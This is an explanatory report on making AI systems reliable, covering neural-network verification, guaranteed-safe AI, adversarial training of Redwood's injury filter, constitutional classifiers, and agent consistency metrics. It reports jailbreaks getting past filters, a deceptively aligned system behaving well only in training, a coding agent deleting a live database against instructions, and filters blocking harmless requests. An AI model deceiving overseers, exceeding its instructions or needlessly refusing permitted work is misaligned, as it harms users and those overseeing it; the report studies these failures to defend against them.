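1. State the rule as a range for each input and a condition on the output.
2. Write the network as a set of equations, one for each unit.
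3. Add the opposite of the condition, and search for an input that satisfies everything at once.

Any such input is a counterexample. If the search shows that none exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

A network with one input *x*, two hidden units *a* and *b*, and one output *y* is small enough to check by hand:

*a* = max(0, *x*)  *b* = max(0, −*x*)  *y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose the rule is that *y* must not exceed 1.5 for any *x* between −1 and 1. The search then looks for an *x* in this range that breaks the rule. If *x* is zero or more, *a* equals *x* and *b* is zero, so *y* equals *x* and is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is zero and *b* equals −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. These two cases cover every *x* in the range, which proves the rule for infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.8 instead, the first case would produce a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

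Each unit is either active, when it passes on its total, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, only linear formulas remain, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve them quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids trying most of them. It lets a unit's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input and corrects these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units often determined the states of all the others.

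No such shortcut is likely to work for every network, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Another problem of this kind is deciding whether all the statements on a list can be true together. If *p*, *q* and *r* are each 0 or 1, the statement "*p* or *q* or *r*" has the value 1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q* − *r*), which one hidden unit can compute. A network can therefore represent a long list of such statements, and a verifier that was fast for all networks would also solve this logic problem quickly.

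### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, some on most of the 45 networks and others on only one. The table shows seven of them.

| Situation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
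| Intruder directly ahead (two rules) | Never output "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Output a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never output a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Output "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by 1 network |

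The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Engineers had also noticed this in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. In that case the mistake was in the rule, even though experts had written it and it concerned only a few physical quantities.

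Reluplex also proved that small changes in the inputs could not alter the advice near certain points. For one of these points, it found a counterexample when each input could change by up to 0.05 and proved that none existed for changes of up to 0.025. Katz and colleagues could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks, because this requires comparing two copies of the network. Even the ordinary proofs were slow, with the 41 in the first row taking about 110 hours in total.

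### Bounds and random noise

Later programs save time by calculating limits on each unit's output, a method called bound propagation. In the example above, *x* lies between −1 and 1, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, and *y* cannot exceed 2. This is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, because it ignores the fact that *a* and *b* are never both positive. Better programs use straight lines as limits. Over this range,

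*a* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When the program adds the two, *x* cancels and leaves *y* ≤ 1, which proves the rule without considering separate cases.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate. If the final limit is too loose, the program branches, dividing the input region or a unit's range in two and calculating tighter limits for each part. Graphics processors can work on thousands of parts at once. A completed proof, like one from Reluplex, certifies that no input in the region breaks the rule.

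Randomised smoothing provides a weaker kind of certificate for networks that are too large for this. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. Suppose the noise has strength σ and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would get that label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image shorter than

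σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority label. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For noise of strength 0.25 and a share of 99 per cent, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. The formula matches Ford and colleagues' for a flat boundary between classes, which is the worst case in this theorem.

The certificate covers only the majority vote, not the network's output on a single image. It holds only with high probability, because the user has to estimate *p* from a sample, often of tens of thousands of copies. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49 per cent of the full-size ImageNet photographs they tested, against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, would alter each colour value by only about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

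### How large a network can be

Verification programs compete every year on a shared set of problems, and 13 took part in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the best used bound propagation with branching. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving the rule in 139 and finding a violation in 47. The time limit was under two minutes per problem, and the winner often needed less than three seconds. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours for each proof in the first row of the table.

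The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far larger than ACAS Xu. The winning program proved all 18 rules about it, but each rule concerned a single photograph, and some allowed only one pixel to change. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Three much smaller networks read German road signs, the best with 96 per cent accuracy. No program could prove any of the 45 rules about them, and the winner found violations of 36.

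Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The next table shows some of the best such networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a program has proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Images | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
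| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 step out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A buyer who wanted protection against changes of 8 steps would therefore have to accept many more ordinary errors, and would still have a certificate for only about a third of the images.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competing programs, excluding an early one with a known bug, returned 180 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one from the winner. Other mistakes may have gone unnoticed, because the rules accept a reported proof unless another program finds a counterexample. One program reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, while the winner reported only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so the first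 program got full marks. It may have been right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers want programs to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

### From the network to the aircraft

A proof about ACAS Xu covers what one network outputs at one moment. Whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on sensor errors, how quickly the aircraft turns, what the intruder does, and the advice that follows a second later. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on safe regions to show that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

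Such a proof needs a model of how both aircraft move. A program can start with a range of possible positions, work out every piece of advice the network might give, and calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later. It then repeats this for the rest of the encounter. The program has to round each range outwards to avoid missing a possible position, so the ranges grow, and after many steps they may include collisions that could never happen.

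Another approach is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the aircraft, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the controller always reduces this number, the aircraft must settle into the state where the number is lowest. Finding the function is hard, but checking it requires examining only one step of motion. The 2026 competition included 80 such problems about a small drone, and the winner proved 68 and found violations in the other 12. To make the problems manageable, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone would still have to show how far the real drone can depart from it.

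### A pedestrian in pixels

The rules for ACAS Xu could be precise because "directly ahead" is a range of angles. Nobody can define "pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, since no such range covers images of both a child in a dark coat under a tree and an adult in a wheelchair at noon while leaving out images without pedestrians. If engineers had a formula that separated all images with pedestrians from all images without them, they could use it in place of the network.

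Engineers therefore settle for rules about small changes to single images. In the 2026 competition, the rule for a simplified object detector required at least one of the detector's boxes to still contain the same object with enough confidence after such a change. The winner proved that the rule held in 66 of 72 cases.

A more ambitious method replaces the pixels with a few meaningful numbers. Cai, Arjomandbigdeli and Bak trained one network to generate camera images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The rule requires the estimate to be close to the true distance for every combination of the five numbers in a given range. This has the same form as a rule for ACAS Xu, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 problems. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator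 never produces a van covered in snow, the proof leaves out such vans without the engineers knowing.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 a group that included Russell and Tegmark proposed extending this kind of proof to AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system guaranteed safe if it has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
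- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the model.

This is close to the theorem in Russell and colleagues' agenda, with the world model as the assumptions φ and the specification as the requirements ψ. The guarantee can be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or an upper limit on its probability. The proposal does not depend on how engineers built the system, so the system could be a neural network that nobody understands.

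Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they would provide, from no model at all, through simulators learned from data, to models derived from the laws of physics. They rank specifications similarly. One intermediate option is a logical formula in which neural networks define the human concepts. For example, a car's specification could require it to stop for anything a particular network recognises as a pedestrian. This makes the rule possible to write, but the rule doesn't cover a person the network misses.

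Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a ten-hour flight with one decision a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each, this lower bound is 96.5 per cent. Meeting aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours would require a far better model.

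People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. This raises the same difficulty as the haulier's adversary. If the set includes everything a pedestrian could physically do, the car can hardly move, because someone on the kerb might always step out. If engineers leave some behaviours out, the proof holds only if people never behave in those ways.

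### The critics

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the most substantial criticisms of the approach, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of its supporters. Dickson objected that most advocates expect proofs that reduce the failure rate of complex physical systems to zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. This is a fair reading of the proposal, but a small calculated probability of harm is reliable only if the world model is correct.

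In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could construct a set of behaviours certain to include everything human psychology might produce, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. A comment under the same post called the idea of specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties "risible". Its writer liked the plan to monitor systems in use but thought monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That last objection is weak, because a proof holds only while its assumptions do, and monitoring can detect when they fail.

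Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second is less so, because an AI might predict people well without giving engineers a model they could inspect and use in a proof.

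### The UK programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent two years trying to put these ideas into practice, with Dalrymple as the first director. ARIA originally aimed to show that AI could operate in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

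ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI for the programme, but cancelled this in late 2025. The director explained in an interview with ARIA (2025) that general models would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the total budget as £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Existing projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion.

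Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says the changes are partly due to the speed of AI progress, and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in 2027, and its main product will be a free set of tools that AI agents can use to build models and write proofs. Ammann hopes others will later apply the tools to power grids, transport and medical devices.

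Engineers can also write better specifications in cybersecurity, because a rule that one program must never read another's memory refers only to things inside the computer. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used verified components such as the seL4 kernel in real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. The main obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs, which AI can now reduce.

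### What machine-written proofs can change

AI agents can now do much of the work that once made formal proof so laborious. A small program can check each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. AI also helps build the verifiers. Over two months, two researchers used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8, to write the program that came second in the 2026 competition.

This should make larger networks and longer flights easier to analyse, but the hardness result still holds. If a closely related standard conjecture in computer science is correct, some true statements about networks have no short proof. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by designing networks that are easier to verify.

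Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to put most of their trust in the specifications and assumptions behind them. Some of the programme's tools are therefore meant to help people write and check specifications, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a rule allows or forbids. ACAS Xu shows how this can work. Reluplex found that 35 networks broke a rule, and people who understood the system decided that the rule was wrong. They could decide this because each counterexample was a short list of distances, angles and speeds. For a rule about pedestrians, each counterexample would be a photograph that someone had to judge, and AI could produce these photographs much faster than people could review them.

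## A text filter meant almost never to fail

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who had helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, argued that powerful AI systems must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar or very rare inputs, because a single failure might do irreversible damage. In his view, good average performance on the training distribution was therefore not enough.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that adding an enormous penalty for catastrophes to an average training objective still gives only an average-case guarantee. If a catastrophe has a loss of one million and occurs once in ten billion inputs, it adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, and the training examples probably won't include one.

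Christiano listed three ways to improve worst-case performance. In adversarial training, engineers search for inputs that cause catastrophic failures and train the system on them. They can also try to prove that no such inputs exist, although this faces the problems of scale and specification that limited the ACAS Xu proofs. Or they can study the system's internal workings for signs of how it might fail. He warned that training against the signs people understand might leave only signs they don't understand. He thought all three approaches were difficult but could support one another.

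He was most worried about systems that stay competent but pursue a goal nobody intended. He thought that eliminating ordinary mistakes in the worst case was neither possible nor necessary.

### Training against an adversary

Researchers developed adversarial training mainly on images. Let *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) be the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and let *S* be the set of changes δ that an adversary may make to the image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

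minimum over θ of the average over images of [maximum over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

Adversarial training minimizes a network's average loss after an adversary has made the most harmful allowed change to each image. Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on a photograph and 3.0 on the worst allowed version of it, while network B has losses of 0.3 and 0.6. B is better under adversarial training because its loss on the worst version is lower, although A would be better under ordinary training, which uses only the original photograph.

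If the bracket is close to zero for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network. But the formula averages the bracket over images, so the result can be close to zero even if allowed changes to a few images do fool the network.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search called projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random allowed change to the image.
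2. Work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction, and pull the result back if it leaves *S*.
4. Repeat several times, then train the network on the altered image with its original label.

They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same. This suggested that other attacks using the same kind of information would not do much better, but it did not rule out a much more harmful change that such searches rarely find.

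### The record on images

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in images in 2013. The sphere theorem does not show whether adversarial examples are inevitable in real photographs, so the evidence comes from experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with a standard set of attacks. The table shows its results for CIFAR-10 when the adversary may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

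| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best on the leaderboard, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the best network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026, so an adversary can still defeat the best defence on more than a quarter of the images.

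This protection also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The best ordinary network gets 99.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right, so the robust network that leads the table makes about 13 times as many errors when nobody is attacking it. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on this test than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

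High scores under attack can also be misleading. A defence called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent on the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a modified attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent. Two other defences, published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, scored below 0.3 per cent on the standard attacks. Certificates avoid this problem, but they cover far fewer images when the allowed changes are this large.

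More computing power alone probably won't solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. People also scored only about 90 per cent in a small test, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer matched their labels. So even the simple rule that a small change must not alter the label is sometimes wrong.

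### Redwood's story filter

An adversary who can write any text has many more options than one who can only adjust pixels slightly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried adversarial training against this freer adversary in a project Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not describe anyone getting injured.

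A language model writes a continuation of an excerpt. A classifier then estimates the probability that the continuation describes an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the continuation and tries another. The worst case is the worst possible combination of excerpt and continuation, however strange, and a "catastrophe" is any description of an injury that the classifier accepts.

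Injuries in stories stand in for more serious harms. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing the problem of safe AI into two parts: it can be hard to judge whether an action was good, and a system can still fail catastrophically on rare occasions even if people can judge every action. Most readers can recognise an injury, so the project could concentrate on rare failures.

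The team took its excerpts from an archive of fan fiction. Contractors labelled 166,210 excerpts, each with a continuation, for the first training set. Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the team selected passages likely to contain them, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon but not near any food. This raised the share of examples with injuries to about 10 per cent. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death also counted. When contractors were unsure, the team treated the example as an injury in training.

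The team then looked for the classifier's mistakes in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the versions that the classifier accepted. After contractors had labelled them, this added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

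After each round, the team trained a new classifier on a mixture of the original examples and all the adversarial ones so far. They kept the total at 166,210 examples, so that any improvement would come from the kind of examples and not their number.

### A strict threshold and a small gain

The team set the thresholds as low as it could without making the stories noticeably worse. They were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the system accepted a sentence only if the classifier's estimated probability of an injury was below about 0.2 per cent. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless examples and more than half of the sentences that the language model proposed. Yet when readers compared filtered and unfiltered continuations, they preferred the filtered one just over 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Discarding a good sentence does little harm to the story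 because it can continue in many other ways.

Contractors also labelled 100,033 ordinary examples for a final test, of which 2,447 contained injuries.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
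| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

About 2.4 per cent of unfiltered continuations contained an injury, so the first classifier and its strict threshold cut the failure rate by a factor of about 800 before any adversarial training. The further fall with adversarial training, from 3.0 to 2.2 per 100,000, is not statistically significant, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6. To detect a difference this small reliably, the team would have had to label several million examples for each classifier.

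Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to deliberately find a failure, with or without the tool. The final classifier also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled its predecessors nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that training had not removed.

Even so, the classifier did much worse in the worst case than on ordinary outputs. At three failures per 100,000 ordinary outputs, a person would have to read about 33,000 of them to find one failure, but a contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes.

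### The team's second reading

Redwood Research later judged its first announcement too positive. The team had aimed to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but admitted in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that it "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had not measurably reduced them.

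Serious failures also remained. In one example, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, yet the classifier gave a 0.10 per cent probability of injury, below the threshold. A member of the team found this example in about 40 minutes. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had cut a throat the day before. The team blamed its own instructions, which had asked contractors for the lowest possible score rather than the most obvious injury.

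The classifier had also learned surprisingly little from the adversarial examples. The team tested it on rewritten passages kept out of training, most of which contained injuries, and it gave more than 99 per cent of them a probability of injury below one half. Its strict threshold could still catch many of these passages, because a score of 0.01 was enough for rejection.

The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' attacks. The team had updated the classifier only once during the final round of collection, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks instead of having to find new ones. The classifier was also small, and a larger one would probably have interpreted more of the passages correctly.

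These flaws make the experiment weak evidence against adversarial training in general. Redwood Research drew the narrower conclusion that people should not expect robustness to come easily on a difficult task. It wanted the next task to be one where only a capable system could cause a catastrophe, so that a failure would not just be a misread sentence.

### Why other failures remain

Adversarial training corrects the kinds of failure its adversary finds. The remaining failures are those the adversary is bad at finding, so they tend to differ from the ones in training. Good results on known kinds of failure are therefore weak evidence about the remaining ones.

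In Christiano's illustration, finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds. A year of searching then finds 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching finds only ten more. A system in use can encounter far more situations than its developers can test, so it may fail in ways they never found.

How long it takes to find a failure also depends on who is searching. A long search that finds nothing shows only that those testers rarely succeed, and others with a better tool or a different idea may find failures much faster. Redwood Research's own researchers found more obvious injuries than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently.

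Testers can't trigger some failures because nobody can produce the necessary input. For example, an AI system might behave well until it sees a valid record of Bitcoin transactions long enough to show that the year is 2030. Testers today could not forge this record because that would take too much computation. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary would only have to describe such a situation, and engineers would penalise the system if it would fail there. They would still need a way to predict the system's behaviour in that situation.

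The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores another approach, which estimates the probability of a rare failure without finding an input that causes it. The paper treats deceptive alignment as a particularly dangerous case for adversarial training. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, and it may stop behaving well once it is in use. Training it on the failures that testers find might teach it to recognise tests.

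### Filters on deployed language models

AI companies now use classifiers to filter what their language models write. These classifiers need to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed filters called constitutional classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow and block.

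The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several designs by asking people to extract answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

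| Filter | High-risk attacks | Testers' queries | Attacks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

These rates come from people trying to break the filters, so they are not comparable with Redwood's failure rate on ordinary stories. The numbers of attacks are also small. If the first two designs were equally vulnerable, the classifier that reads the question and answer together would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. But there is good reason to expect an improvement, because an answer in disguised language may look harmless without the question.

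Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by giving most conversations only a light check. In their two-stage design, about 10 per cent of traffic went on to the stronger classifier. Their final system begins with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already produces while writing its answer. This system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in real traffic and needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that reads question and answer together.

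In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That is a strong result, but it doesn't guarantee that no such attack exists. Paid testers had earlier failed to find one against the two-stage design, and then experts outside that programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

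### The cost of a wide safety margin

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was good enough at cybersecurity and biology to be useful to attackers, so the company blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin. A jailbreak that shifts the boundary between blocked and allowed requests only a little should unlock requests in the margin, not dangerous ones.

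Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of exchanges, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new filters covered more subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that with the filters active, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent.

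At launch the filters blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic rewrote the rules with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in August. The filters still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

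Blocked requests normally go to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. This makes a strict threshold more tolerable, just as it helped that Redwood's system could try another sentence. But the weaker model may not be able to answer a technical question correctly. Users may also have to pay for the blocked attempt. According to Anthropic's help pages, the company charges for some requests that its biology filter stops before the model has written anything, and it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

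Amazon researchers bypassed the filter despite this wide margin. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government learned of this within three days of the launch. It imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic then found that weaker models could do the same things, so it considered the bypass minor. It trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

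A persistent attacker could still get past a filter that blocked 99 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic believes it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it has proposed a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to each one. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that helped someone find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored high. It would score 0 today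 because every scanner can detect that flaw.

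## Language-model agents and consistency across runs

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a booking system or a command line, so that it can carry out whole tasks in many steps. An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because the model chooses its words partly at random and an early difference can change every later step. For agents, worst-case reliability means success on the worst of several runs of a task, including runs where the wording or the surroundings differ slightly.

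Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, usually don't show how consistent an agent is across runs, because testers often run each task once and report the share solved. Suppose two agents each score 80 per cent on 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task each time it tries. If a user runs one of agent A's 80 tasks eight times, agent A succeeds every time, while agent B has about a 17 per cent chance (0.8⁸) of doing so.

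Researchers write pass^*k* for the probability that all of *k* runs succeed, and pass@*k* for the probability that at least one does. The table gives the averages over all 100 tasks.

| | One run | All eight runs (pass^8) | At least one of eight (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 17% | over 99.9% |

Agent A is easier to manage because its user can learn which tasks to give to a person instead. Agent B is more useful to someone who can recognise a bad result and try again.

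### Four dimensions from safety engineering

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making assess their systems. They found four recurring concerns and devised twelve metrics for them, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, cost |
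| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change a little? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how harmful is this? | Compliance, severity of harm |

If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². With five runs, this is 1 if all end the same way, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the metric is separate from accuracy. The metric somewhat overstates consistency when there are few runs. Agent B would average 0.49 over five runs, not 0.36, because it would solve about a third of the tasks five times in a row by luck.

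Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Calibration compares stated confidence with results, so an agent should succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks for which it states 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the AUROC for telling successes from failures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It equals 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

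Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. One of their examples is a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and injected faults into about a fifth of tool calls.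 They turned off random word choice where they could, but results still varied, partly because rounding errors depend on how busy the servers are.

The table shows four of the 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, including the least and the most accurate.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
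| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

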